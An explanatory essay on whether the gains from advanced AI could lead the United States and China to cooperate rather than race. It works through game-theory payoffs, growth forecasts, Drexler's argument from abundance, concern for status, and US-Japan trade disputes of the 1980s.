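# Shared gains from AI as an incentive for great-power cooperation

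## The hope and the three doubts

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and companies in both countries are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most cognitive work. Some also aim to build superintelligence, which would far exceed people. Writers on AI policy speak of an AI race when competitors give up safety or restraint to get there first. Several of these writers think that if advanced AI makes everyone much richer, rival powers might stop racing and agree to share. People have had similar hopes for trade and the peaceful use of nuclear energy, and scholars of international relations have identified several reasons such hopes can fail.

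Rivals compete hard today partly because resources are scarce, and the hope is that abundance would change this. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2018) asked what would change if humanity had a thousand times as much. Even a small share would leave a state far better off than it is now. Grabbing a larger share would add little that it still needed, and would risk a war or an accident in which it could lose everything. Each side should then prefer a safe, agreed share to a gamble on the whole. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a 2026 survey of such ideas, lists the conditions for this to work. The parties must value each extra unit of wealth less as they grow richer, and must care more about what they have than about who has most. They must also reach their agreements before anyone obtains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let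 one actor impose its will on all others.

There are three reasons to doubt this hope. First, states may care less about how much they gain than about whether a rival gains more. Second, steps that one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and provoke a response. Scholars call this the security dilemma. Third, a deal that both sides prefer to conflict can still fail because one side will later have the reason and the power to break it. Scholars call this a commitment problem.

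All three doubts relate to anarchy, which in this field means only that no authority stands above states. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis explained that since nobody can make and enforce international law, a policy that works well if others cooperate may bring disaster if they do not. Leaders also cannot bind their successors, so a friendly rival may later turn hostile. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) made commitment problems central to the study of why rational states fight. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay that applies his work to AI, treats these problems as a leading source of the risk of pre-emptive war.

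### Who is racing

As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from the American developers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are some months behind and release many of their models with open weights, which anyone can download and run. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* (July 2026) cites an estimate of more than $109 billion in private AI investment in the United States in 2024, compared with $9.3 billion in China. But it adds that the Chinese government spent about $900 billion over a decade on AI, quantum technology and biotechnology.

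Both governments back their own AI industries, and since 2022 they have fought over chips and occasionally talked about safety. But they expect different things from AI. According to *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, American growth plans rely on the promise that frontier AI will transform productivity, while Beijing is spreading cheaper, narrower systems through factories and consumer services. An offer to share the gains from AGI is worth less to a government that expects most of its gains from AI to come from existing factories.

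### Absolute and relative gains

An absolute gain is how much a party gains compared with what it had before, while a relative gain is how much more or less it gains than its rival. Suppose country A has an income of 100 and country B an income of 60, and a deal over AI would raise them to 150 and 120. Both would gain in absolute terms, A by 50 and B by 60. Economists would call the deal a Pareto improvement, a change that leaves at least one party better off and none worse off. But A's lead would shrink from 40 to 30. A government in A that judges the deal by its people's incomes would sign, but one that judges it by A's lead may refuse, particularly if it thinks B will one day use its income against A.

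Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, showed that the pursuit of relative gains obstructs cooperation between two actors, but much less so when there are more. Cooperation is therefore harder in a contest that Washington and Beijing both see as between only the two of them.

### Two games

Game theorists study situations like the AI race with small tables of payoffs. In the tables below, each side either restrains itself (for example, by developing AI slowly enough to keep it safe) or races. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers are invented, and only their order and rough size matter.

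This is a prisoner's dilemma:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back too and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. Trust would not help, because a side that was certain its rival would hold back would still do better by racing.

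Jervis listed several changes that make cooperation more likely in such a game, and one of them is to increase what both sides gain from cooperating. Raise the reward for joint restraint from 3 to 6 and leave everything else alone:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 6, 6 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains itself, A now does best by doing the same, because it gets 6 rather than 5. If B races, A does best by racing. This is a trust dilemma, better known as a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a rabbit. Joint restraint has become stable because neither side wants to leave it. Joint racing is also stable, and a side that expects the other to race will race.

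With these numbers, A should restrain itself only if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same. If the reward rises to 10, a one in six chance that B will restrain itself is enough. A large reward therefore both removes the temptation to cheat and makes a cautious government willing to risk trusting its rival.

A larger loss from misplaced trust raises the confidence each side needs before it will cooperate. Jervis thought fear of exploitation was the strongest driver of the security dilemma. If the side that holds back while the other races loses 20 instead of getting 0, A needs to be about 81 percent sure that B will hold back, even with a reward of 10. A rival with a decisive strategic advantage could inflict a loss that large or much larger. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) adds that sanctions and a damaged reputation, the usual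 penalties for breaking an agreement, lose their force against a state that would gain such an advantage by breaking it.

To encourage restraint, the gains from AI must also make joint restraint more attractive relative to racing. The second table differs from the first only in its higher payoff for joint restraint. Had AI instead multiplied every number in the first table by ten, joint restraint would bring 30 and racing alone 50, so both sides would be richer but would still race. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND study, reaches a similar conclusion with a formal model. In that model, the temptation to speed up depends on the gap between the prizes for coming first and second, weighed against the danger that haste brings to both sides. Adding the same sum to both prizes does not change that gap. Benefit sharing,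 which means deliberately giving other countries AI resources, access to AI systems or money earned from AI, could narrow the gap, or could reward restraint directly if the giver makes it conditional on restraint.

### How large the gains might be

The case for enormous gains depends on AI doing research as well as production. People are the scarce input in both. If AI could do both jobs, extra output would pay for more machines, which would produce more ideas and raise output again, so growth would speed up from year to year. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews several models of this kind. The economist Anton Korinek describes an economy after AGI in which productivity could grow by more than 18 percent a year, while wages collapse unless governments redistribute. Erdil and Besiroglu put roughly even odds on explosive growth by 2100 if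 AI broadly replaces human labor.

Skeptics argue that the tasks AI still cannot do will limit growth. If a product takes ten hours of human work and AI takes over nine at no cost, output per hour of human work rises tenfold and then stops rising, because the tenth hour still needs a person. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI in research, traces this argument through recent growth theory, where economists call such leftover tasks "weak links". It also cites a 2026 model in which growth runs away despite weak links if automation spreads fast enough. The conditions for runaway growth are demanding even when AI automates AI research, according to work by Davidson that *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) summarizes.

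Estimates for the next decade are far smaller. Daron Acemoglu of MIT calculated in 2024 that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labor and capital, by at most 0.66 percent over ten years. Goldman Sachs expected a 7 percent gain in world output over a similar period, and *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) uses that figure for one of its growth scenarios. Anthropic extrapolated from the use of its own models in late 2025 and estimated a gain of 1.8 percent a year in American labor productivity. Acemoglu based his estimate on what AI could do at the time, so it is only weak evidence about a world with AGI.

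Karger and colleagues surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, forecasters with strong records and the public. The median forecast in every group was US growth of 2.5 percent a year. Respondents also considered a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. In that scenario, economists expected growth of 3.5 percent in 2050 and AI experts expected 5.3 percent, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*. The economists gave the scenario a 14 percent chance. It would make the US economy in 2050 about a quarter larger than in their main forecast, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert gave a one-in-ten chance, under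 rapid progress, of growth of at least 10 percent in advanced economies in 2050.

Compound growth turns these rates into something comparable with Drexler's thousandfold. The table assumes that each rate holds steady.

| Annual growth | Whose figure | Size after 25 years | Years to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Median of every group surveyed | 1.9 times | 280 |
| 3.5% | Economists, rapid AI progress | 2.4 times | 201 |
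| 5.3% | AI experts, rapid AI progress | 3.6 times | 134 |
| 10% | One-in-ten case, rapid AI progress | 11 times | 72 |
| 18% | Korinek's model (productivity) | 63 times | 42 |

At the growth rates most economists expect, AI's gains look like those of a very good trade agreement, which is little support for the argument from abundance. That argument requires growth something like that in the bottom two rows. AI's rapid progress since the survey appeared in March 2026 would not settle the dispute by itself, because Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how soon it will arrive.

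AI already shows up in American growth figures as investment. Without information-processing equipment and software, the category that includes data centers, output grew by only 0.1 percent in the first half of 2025, according to CSIS. The economy seems to be spending heavily on AI without yet being much more productive because of it. In March 2026 Jerome Powell, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, said that productivity had picked up four or five years earlier for other reasons and that the effects of generative AI had hardly begun to show. Governments deciding now whether to restrain themselves would therefore have to rely on forecasts of AI's gains.

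### Gains that divide, gains that spread and gains of rank

The size of AI's gains matters, but so does how far two rivals can both have them, which varies from one gain to another. Rivals can divide money, computing power and access to AI systems in any proportion, and the owner of a system can also withdraw access. Negotiators can offer more or less of each and stop providing it if the other side cheats.

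Knowledge is different because one user's benefit doesn't reduce another's. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, is no less useful to a laboratory in Shanghai because one in Boston also uses it, and the same is true of a cure once its recipe is public. Such gains are the easiest to share but also the hardest to bargain with, because a state that will get the cure whether or not it restrains itself has no extra reason for restraint. In the tables, every cell rises together. Secrecy and patents restore the leverage by withholding something that would cost almost nothing to share.

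Other gains are relative. If both sides double their military power, neither gains an advantage over the other, and only one country can be the strongest. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* concedes that such goods stay zero-sum even under abundance. They may also be what countries are racing for. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, trace the American case for racing to the belief that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as hoping for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of America's position after the Soviet collapse.

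The philosophers Babic and Wong disagree in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* (2026). They compare AI competition to a stag hunt, because one country's use of a model does not stop another from using it, and the United States and China could both profit from commerce and from avoiding dangerous mistakes. Their argument holds for software and medicines but not for military rank, where one side's improvement is the other's loss, so a government that cares mostly about rank is still playing the first game.

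The kinds of gain also don't stay separate, since a state can spend money, which is divisible, on weapons. Jervis argued that a state can gain from a benefit that goes entirely to its rival, because the rival then has more reason to cooperate. He added in a footnote that the benefit must not strengthen the rival so much that it becomes a greater menace later.

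## Drexler's argument from a thousandfold increase in resources

Drexler first set out his argument in a 2018 talk in London to members of the effective altruism movement. He expected AI to automate research and development, including research on AI itself, and so enormously expand what people can produce. He published a fuller written version in August 2024. He uses a thousandfold increase to illustrate this expansion, not as a forecast.

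Drexler uses "Paretotopia", a blend of "Pareto" and "utopia", for reachable futures in which almost everyone is much better off than now. He thinks that seeing such a future ahead could bring about "Paretotopian goal alignment", in which rivals' conflicting aims begin to agree because each wants to get there and none wants to put it at risk.

### From a fixed total to a thousandfold

Suppose A and B each hold 0.5 units of resources. If the total is fixed, A can gain only what B loses. If the total grows by half, to 1.5, both can gain, and an equal split gives each of them 0.75. But if A takes 90 percent, B ends up with 0.15, less than a third of what it had. After a thousandfold increase, the total is 1,000, and even if A takes 90 percent, B gets 100, or 200 times what it started with.

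Drexler values these amounts using logarithmic utility, which assumes that each doubling of resources is worth the same. Going from $100,000 to $200,000 is then worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. For individuals, the assumption has some support. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) cites several studies in which life satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income. The value of an outcome to A is the natural logarithm (ln) of the ratio of A's final holdings to its initial 0.5. No change is worth 0, a doubling 0.69 and a halving −0.69.

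With 50 percent growth, an equal share is worth ln 1.5, or 0.41. Taking 90 percent is worth ln 2.7, or 0.99, more than twice as much. But a party that tries to take 90 percent will meet resistance, and Drexler next allows for that risk. Suppose that a failed grab leaves A with what it had at the start. A then compares a certain 0.41 with 0.99 multiplied by its chance of success, and the grab is the better choice unless it fails more than 59 percent of the time. With thousandfold growth, the two values are 6.91 and 7.50, and the grab is the worse choice once the chance of failure exceeds about 8 percent.

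| Growth in the total | Value to A of an equal share | Value to A of taking 90% | Value to B if A takes 90% | Chance of failure at which the grab stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.59 | −1.61 | 100% |
| 1.5 times | 0.41 | 0.99 | −1.20 | 59% |
| 2 times | 0.69 | 1.28 | −0.92 | 46% |
| 10 times | 2.30 | 2.89 | 0.69 | 20% |
| 1,000 times | 6.91 | 7.50 | 5.30 | 8% |

A needs to be careful only if growth is very large. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect a century's worth of technological progress to more than double average incomes. If incomes only doubled, A would still accept a 46 percent risk of failure. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI and robot labor could raise incomes much further, and Drexler's argument depends on that extra growth. They also expect the United States and China to compete by default, even where cooperation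 would be the more rational way to reach abundance.

### What abundance leaves unchanged

In every row of the table, taking 90 percent is worth 0.59 more to A than taking half, because 90 percent is always 1.8 times as much as 50 percent and ln 1.8 is 0.59. Under logarithmic utility, therefore, abundance doesn't reduce the temptation to take 90 percent. It makes A more careful only by raising the value of what A would risk in a fight, from 0.41 to 6.91.

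Drexler's wording sometimes obscures how this argument works. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later summary of his essays, he writes that under logarithmic utility and greatly expanded gains, the marginal utility of capturing a greater share of those gains diminishes. In absolute terms, it increases. Suppose A takes all the growth and leaves B with its original 0.5. Compared with an equal split, this gives A an extra 0.29 in utility when the total grows by half and an extra 0.69 when it grows a thousandfold. The extra utility shrinks only relative to what A would gain from an equal split.

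Abundance works only by raising the stakes, so its effect depends heavily on what happens when a grab fails. If B takes the 90 percent instead, A still gets a tenth of a vastly larger total. The grab is then worth attempting as long as its chance of failure is below 27 percent, whether resources grow by half or a thousandfold. So abundance discourages A only if a failed grab would endanger the growth itself, for instance through a war or an AI accident. It would not discourage a government that expects the race to end peacefully, with one side dominant and both far richer.

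Abundance also adds less to A's caution when a failed grab would be ruinous anyway. Suppose that failure leads to a war that destroys 99 percent of what A already has. A should then give up the grab once the chance of failure reaches 10 percent if the total will grow by half, or 5 percent if it will grow a thousandfold. Most of A's caution in this case comes from fear of war, and nuclear-armed rivals already have that fear without AI.

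### Present holdings and satiable wants

Drexler replies in a footnote, where he admits that logarithmic utility describes people badly over such large changes. He imagines someone with $100,000 a year to spend. Whether that income stays the same or doubles matters a lot to this person. Whether it rises to $100 million or to $200 million matters much less, though logarithmic utility treats the two doublings as equal. Drexler concludes that people judge outcomes from their situation at the time they decide, so having 1,000 times as much looks nearly the same to them as having 1,800 times as much.

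If Drexler is right, the temptation shrinks, and his conclusion is much stronger than logarithmic utility alone would support. But he has replaced logarithmic utility with a utility function that levels off faster. One reason to expect this is that some wants can be fully satisfied. A family that has a good house, good food and the best available medicine gains little from the money to buy them all again.

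A simple formula shows how much difference satiation can make. Let the value of an outcome to A be 1 minus 1/*m*, where *m* is A's final holdings as a multiple of its present ones. Doubling A's holdings then has a value of 0.5, a tenfold increase has a value of 0.9, and no increase has a value above 1. If total resources grow by 50 percent, taking 90 percent of them is worth 0.30 more to A than taking half. If they grow a thousandfold, it is worth only 0.0004 more, and A should not try to take 90 percent if the chance of failure is 1 in 2,250 or higher.

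Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) calculate in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* that a basic income of $40,000 a year for every person alive would take 5 percent of world output if the world economy were 50 to 75 times its 2017 size. That growth is about six doublings, well short of a thousandfold increase. They argue that in such a world it may hardly matter whether a very rich state gives away 0.1 percent of its income or 10 percent, as long as it gives something.

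Economists usually assume the opposite. *AI and the Economy* (2026) assumes that human wants are virtually unlimited and expects land, energy and human time to stay scarce even if AI makes knowledge cheap. People in rich countries have kept finding new things to buy. Drexler's argument requires only that each purchase matter less than the last, so this does not refute him, but it suggests that a hard ceiling like the one in the formula is too favorable to him. The utility of most private consumption probably follows a curve between the logarithm and the ceiling.

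### Whether leaders foresee the gains and believe in them

Measuring gains against present holdings supports Drexler's argument only if leaders face the whole expansion at once. He makes this point in the same footnote, where he distinguishes a series of small decisions from a single decision about a transformation. A thousandfold increase is roughly 17 successive increases of 50 percent. A government that considers only the next increase, and gets used to each new level, faces the 50 percent case 17 times. Each time, the grab is worth attempting unless its chance of failure is above 59 percent.

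The speed of growth therefore matters as much as its eventual size. Bostrom and colleagues note that world output per person has doubled about every 35 years over the past century. They cite the economist Robin Hanson, who argued that the economy might double every year or even every month after human-level machine intelligence. The next table applies logarithmic utility to a government that looks ten years ahead.

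| Annual growth | Size of the total after ten years | Chance of failure at which the grab stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 1.3 times | 70% |
| 10% | 2.6 times | 38% |
| 18% | 5.2 times | 26% |
| 100% (doubling every year) | 1,024 times | 8% |

Only the last row resembles Drexler's picture. Growth of 18 percent a year would be very high by any historical standard, but a leader with a ten-year horizon would accept a one-in-four risk of failure. Ten years is already longer than the two terms an American president can serve.

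Drexler's argument also depends on leaders understanding the prospect of expansion and its implications in advance. One government's understanding is not enough, because if A foresees abundance and B does not, B still behaves as if resources were nearly fixed, and A has to prepare for that. In the 2018 talk, Drexler hoped for a moment when everyone would know that everyone else saw the advantage of changing course. He wanted people to prepare for it by drafting agreements in unofficial talks between countries, known as track-two diplomacy. Governments could then take up the drafts when events had discredited their existing plans.

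Drexler complained in 2018 that policymakers did not believe in any of the technologies that physics and engineering allow. But a leader need not be certain of a thousandfold increase for the prospect to make a grab less attractive. Suppose a leader expects growth of 50 percent but gives a thousandfold increase a one-in-ten chance. The grab then stops being worthwhile at a 36 percent chance of failure, down from 59 percent. If the leader gives the thousandfold increase even odds, the threshold falls to 14 percent. Forecasts collected by Karger and colleagues suggest that most economists would put the chance of such an increase within a few decades far below one in ten.

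Specialists who take superintelligence seriously still disagree about the timing. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's view that superhuman AI agents would probably invent near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology within a year or two of starting work, and calls for harder thinking about what it would take to build things on that scale. Drexler (2025), in *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, is more confident about what AI will eventually make possible than about what it will do next year. On the Effective Altruism Forum, readers of *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide to his work, argued over his record. One called his long-term predictions extremely poor. Another replied that he has almost entirely stopped predicting when technologies will arrive and is worth reading on which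 ones are possible. That is a fair defense of his engineering, but his argument about incentives also depends on when the abundance arrives, because abundance that comes after the period a leader plans for does not affect the leader's choice.

Belief in AI's importance can also push leaders away from cooperation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Trump plainly thinks the stakes are enormous, but he has in mind a prize for one winner. Drexler's argument requires leaders to believe that both sides would gain hugely and that they could lose those gains by fighting.

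### Status and power over others

Rendall and colleagues cite Drexler for the idea that scarcity might largely disappear as a source of conflict, but they also point to *The Mirage of Abundance*, a forthcoming paper by Tyssedal on why AI cannot end scarcity. Tyssedal, a philosopher at the University of Bergen, studies goods whose supply is hard or impossible to increase, including high status, attractive jobs and urban housing. Gains in rank stay scarce even under abundance, and economists call them positional goods, a term from Fred Hirsch.

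Drexler accepts that concern for status limits his argument but thinks that abundance can soften the problem. In the 2018 talk he suggested that the rich could keep their place while poverty disappeared, with billionaires building starships and the world's poorest having only orbital spacecraft. *Gradual paths to collective flourishing* makes a similar case with two people, Alice and Bob. Alice starts with two units of resources, Bob with one, and both double their holdings every year. Alice always has twice as much as Bob, but he reaches each of her levels a year after she does. That delay might not trouble him much if the resources are medicines or houses, but if they are weapons, Alice's two-to-one advantage could matter more to him than his own gains.

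Concern for rank can undo much of the effect of abundance, as a small change to the earlier calculation shows. Suppose a government values its own resources as before but gives equal weight to the logarithm of the ratio between its resources and its rival's. An equal split adds nothing for rank. Taking 90 percent gives the government nine times what its rival has, which adds ln 9, or 2.20. With thousandfold growth, this government will attempt the grab unless the chance of failure exceeds 29 percent, compared with 8 percent for a government that does not care about rank. With 50 percent growth, its threshold is 87 percent. Abundance still makes it more cautious, as Drexler expects, but much less cautious than a government that does not care about rank. A government that cares only about the ratio will attempt the grab at any scale, provided that failure would leave the ratio unchanged.

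Drexler concedes more on power over others. He calls the value people place on it "problematic" and treats it as part of a wider security problem, because those who hold great resources may use them against those who do not. In the later summary he grants that abundance can change what states want without making them secure, and he relies on defensive weapons and verification for security. Rendall and colleagues also accept that growth might ease tensions, but they worry that an AI-driven boom would leave states unsure of the balance of power and afraid that a rival was overtaking them. The argument from abundance requires fast growth, so any easing of tensions would come at the same time as this uncertainty and fear.

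Drexler's concession about power also affects the payoffs in *Coercive Cooperation* (2025). Each side gets 95 points if both seek security and shared wealth. If only one tries to dominate, it gets 100 and the other loses 100. If both try, each side's result could be anywhere between those extremes. Drexler says that informed, rational states that had confidence in each other would cooperate. Taken literally, though, his payoffs make a prisoner's dilemma. A state can get 100 instead of 95 by trying to dominate a cooperative rival. If the rival seeks domination, cooperating means a certain loss of 100, while trying to dominate too offers some chance of avoiding that loss.

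The table gives a state little reason to try to dominate a cooperative rival. A 2.5 percent chance of failing and losing 100 points would be enough to make the attempt no longer worthwhile. But Drexler adds in a footnote that the five-point difference is based on material welfare and may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary" or of recovering sacred national soil. The economics of AI doesn't limit how much a government may value such satisfactions, and if they were worth another 20 points, the attempt would be worthwhile up to an 11 percent chance of failure.

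### What leaders want and what their people gain

The person in Drexler's footnote has $100,000 a year to spend on personal consumption. For such a prosperous citizen, thousandfold growth would be a transformation worth protecting. But presidents, party leaders and the heads of large companies decide whether a country races, and most of them already live about as well as money allows.

Satiation weakens Drexler's argument when the decision rests with leaders who are already rich. If the earlier formula with a ceiling is applied to consumption measured in multiples of an ordinary citizen's, thousandfold growth is worth 0.999 to the citizen but about 0.01 to a leader who already consumes 100 times as much. The leader has almost no personal reason to grab a larger share of consumer goods, but also has almost nothing personal to lose if a fight destroys the growth. Other goals, such as staying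 in office, outranking a rival or earning a place in history, will then decide whether the leader risks a fight. Leaders may also care about their citizens' welfare for its own sake or fear dying in a war, and both would make them more careful.

Bostrom and colleagues think typical individuals also get less and less from additional power. They suggest that most people would prefer guaranteed control over their own life to a 10 percent chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90 percent chance of controlling none. This seems right, but it is weaker evidence about people who have spent decades competing for high office, since politics selects for an unusual interest in power.

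How much rulers care about the public's gains depends partly on how much they need the public. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) cites work by MacInnes and colleagues, who argue that competition between states strongly influences how much they support human flourishing. On their account, a technology that looks beneficial can lower well-being if it makes unequal forms of state more competitive. Bostrom and colleagues describe one way AI could do this. Automated security and surveillance could let a regime survive without support from the public or wider elites, and its members could then keep more of the national output for themselves. The systems that made a country a thousand times richer might therefore also mean that its rulers no longer had to care whether ordinary people received any of the wealth.

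## America and Japan in the 1980s: does it matter who gains more?

In the 1980s Japan was catching up with the United States economically without becoming a military threat. It was an ally that hosted American bases and relied on American nuclear weapons, and trade made both countries richer. If American officials still worried that Japan was gaining more, fear of war cannot be the only reason governments care about relative gains.

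Kenneth Waltz gave the standard reason for such worries in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). An insecure state has to ask how the gains from cooperation will be divided, because a partner that gains twice as much could use the difference to damage or destroy it. Scholars call Waltz's approach structural realism. Its main opponents, neoliberal institutionalists such as Robert Keohane, expect states to look mostly at their own gains. They see cheating as the main obstacle to cooperation, and one that rules and monitoring can reduce.

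### A friendly country catches up

On one measure of economic development, the American level was nearly five times Japan's in the mid-1950s but only 1.3 times by the mid-1980s. From 1985 the American trade deficit with Japan was about $50 billion a year. The Holmes Report's *Japan Inc. Meets Our Town USA* (1990) notes that Americans bought more than $93 billion of Japanese goods in 1989, up from $66 billion five years earlier. Even before the revolutions in eastern Europe that year, 68 percent of Americans thought Japan's economic threat was more serious than the Soviet military threat. A Pew Research Center survey (1989) found that a huge share of the public thought Japan was the world's leading economic power, although the American economy was still much larger.

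Some specialists shared the public's concern. In *Industrial Competitiveness and American National Security*, Borrus and Zysman (1991) warned that relative economic decline and failing technological leadership would soon undermine American power. This could happen even if Japan never attacked, because a country that must buy key components abroad has less freedom to act.

Many Americans also thought Japan was cheating. In their comparison of America's trade conflicts with Japan and China, Bown and McCulloch (2009) describe American policies based on the belief that foreign subsidies, industrial policy and currency manipulation had created an unfair advantage. This makes the episode harder to interpret, because someone who thought Japan's market was closed might have wanted it opened simply to sell more there, without caring which country was ahead.

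### Fighters, satellites and televisions

In 1991, the political scientist Michael Mastanduno studied three disputes between America and Japan and found clear signs that people in the American government were seeking relative gains. They had more success in some disputes than in others.

The first dispute was over the FSX, a fighter that Japan had originally wanted to build alone. Under American pressure, Japan agreed in 1988 to develop it jointly, based on the American F-16. The agreement would give Japan a proven design and American firms work they would otherwise have lost. But critics in Congress and the Commerce Department feared that Japanese firms would learn enough to build airliners and challenge Boeing. The incoming Bush administration reopened the agreement in 1989, secured about 40 percent of the production work for American firms and restricted Japan's access to some of the aircraft's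 software. The project went ahead, and the plane entered service as the F-2. The two governments had long kept defense and trade separate, but by then the two overlapped. *The U.S.-Japan Security Relationship After the Cold War* examines this change, with the FSX as one of its cases.

Washington pressed harder over satellites. Japan's government was buying them from Japanese firms that were still learning the business, although American firms led the world. In 1989 the United States named satellites as a target under Super 301, a trade provision that let it threaten retaliation against countries it judged unfair. The next year Japan agreed to let foreign firms bid for its government satellites, except research satellites. Ito, in *U.S. Political Pressure and Economic Liberalization in East Asia*, sorts American pressure on Japan into three types. One limited Japanese exports, another opened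 Japan's market in ways that also helped Japanese consumers, and the Super 301 type sought gains for the United States alone. The satellite agreement fits relative-gains theory, since it deprived a future competitor of a protected home market. But it also promised more sales for American firms, so a government that cared only about absolute gains might have wanted it too.

High-definition television is the clearest case of a government declining to act on fears that another country would gain more. Japan had a working system years ahead of anyone else. Rhonda Crane compared the electronics industry to a food chain in which advanced television was linked to many other industries, and warned that a wrong choice could harm the economy and national security. American electronics firms asked for more than $1 billion in federal help. President Bush's economic advisers, who thought markets should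 choose which industries succeed, turned them down. American engineers then developed all-digital television, which made Japan's analog system obsolete and showed that those who wanted the government to act on relative gains had misjudged which country would gain more.

The Cato Institute's *Market Opening or Corporate Welfare* explains American policy without appealing to relative gains, and treats demands for fixed shares of the Japanese market as special favors for politically powerful firms. A 1986 agreement on semiconductors, for example, was meant to guarantee American producers a share of Japan's market while restricting exports of Japanese chips. Lobbying explains why the 1989 list of Super 301 targets included wood products, which have little to do with national power. It explains the outcome on HDTV less well, because the electronics firms lobbied hard and got almost nothing. Concern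 about relative gains, lobbying and officials' free-market beliefs all seem to have influenced policy, and which had the most influence depended on the agency in charge.

The cases show that a government can worry about an ally's gains even when war with it is almost unthinkable. They also show that the consequences can be modest. Washington renegotiated one contract, opened one market and left one industry without support, but it never tried to stop Japan's economy from growing.

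### The Tokyo Round trade codes

Joseph Grieco, who did more than anyone to develop the realist argument about relative gains, found similar worries between the United States and the European Community. He studied how the two sides applied a set of codes from the Tokyo Round of trade negotiations, which ended in 1979. The codes dealt with barriers other than tariffs, such as technical standards, subsidies and rules for government purchasing.

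Neoliberals had reason to expect these codes to work. The main parties were few, friendly and prosperous, they dealt with each other constantly, and each code had a committee to watch for violations. Some codes did work well, but others ran into trouble, partly, Grieco argued, because Europeans feared that strict application would help American firms more than European ones. Better monitoring would not have removed that fear, because the Europeans were worried about the effects of full compliance.

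Grieco's study is good evidence that concern about relative gains can slow cooperation between allies, but the Europeans stayed in the system and transatlantic trade kept growing.

### How much growth people would give up

A direct way to measure concern about relative gains is to ask people what they would give up to stay ahead. In 1990 Robert Reich, then at Harvard, asked several groups of Americans, including one of economists, to choose between two futures. In the first, the American economy would grow by 25 percent over a decade and Japan's by 75 percent. In the second, America's would grow by 8 percent and Japan's by about 10 percent. The economists chose the first, but most people in the other groups chose the second. In a *Wall Street Journal* and NBC poll that summer, 86 percent of Americans preferred slower growth in both countries to faster growth that let Japan take the lead.

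These questions are abstract, and people answer differently when they would notice the cost. In a 1991 poll, six in ten Americans favored laws that would severely limit Japanese imports (Los Angeles Times, 1991). But when an earlier poll asked about a tariff that would make Japanese products more expensive, only 48 percent were in favor and 44 percent opposed, according to Time's *A Mix of Admiration, Envy and Anger*.

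It also matters which country gains more. David Rousseau asked Americans about a trade agreement that would bring small gains to the United States and major gains to another country. They were more willing to support it if the other country was Russia or Canada than if it was China or Japan. Fear of military enemies alone can't easily explain this result, because Japan is an ally and Russia is not.

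More recent experiments concentrate on China. *Power Transitions and International Economic Cooperation* (Nguyen, Sattler and Schweinberger, 2022) cites an experiment in which Yeung and Quek told Americans that removing import limits would benefit both the United States and China. When they added that the Chinese would gain much more, support fell by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale, compared with only 0.29 when the other country was unnamed. But when a policy helped Americans by hurting foreigners, respondents liked it less after hearing that the foreigners would lose even more. This was true even if the foreigners were Chinese.

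Nguyen and colleagues surveyed 1,900 Americans and 2,494 Chinese in the winter of 2020 to 2021. They asked about a proposed trade agreement after showing some respondents a forecast of which economy would be larger by 2030. On a scale from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support), Americans who saw no forecast averaged 0.7. Those who read that an unnamed partner would overtake the United States averaged 0.4, and those who read that China would do so averaged 0.1. Even the larger drop moved the average only from mild support to near indifference.

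Concern about relative gains was only part of the reason support fell. In China, support fell by 28 percent when the partner was the United States, even though those respondents had read that China would overtake it. Fear of falling behind cannot explain that drop, so hostility toward the other country must explain some of it, and probably some of the American reaction to China as well.

Some people ignore the other side's gains. In Mutz and Kim's *Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences* (2017), Americans as a whole supported a policy that created American jobs, whether the trade partner gained or lost jobs. Only those who saw trade as zero-sum, or who believed some groups should rank above others, objected more when the partner also gained.

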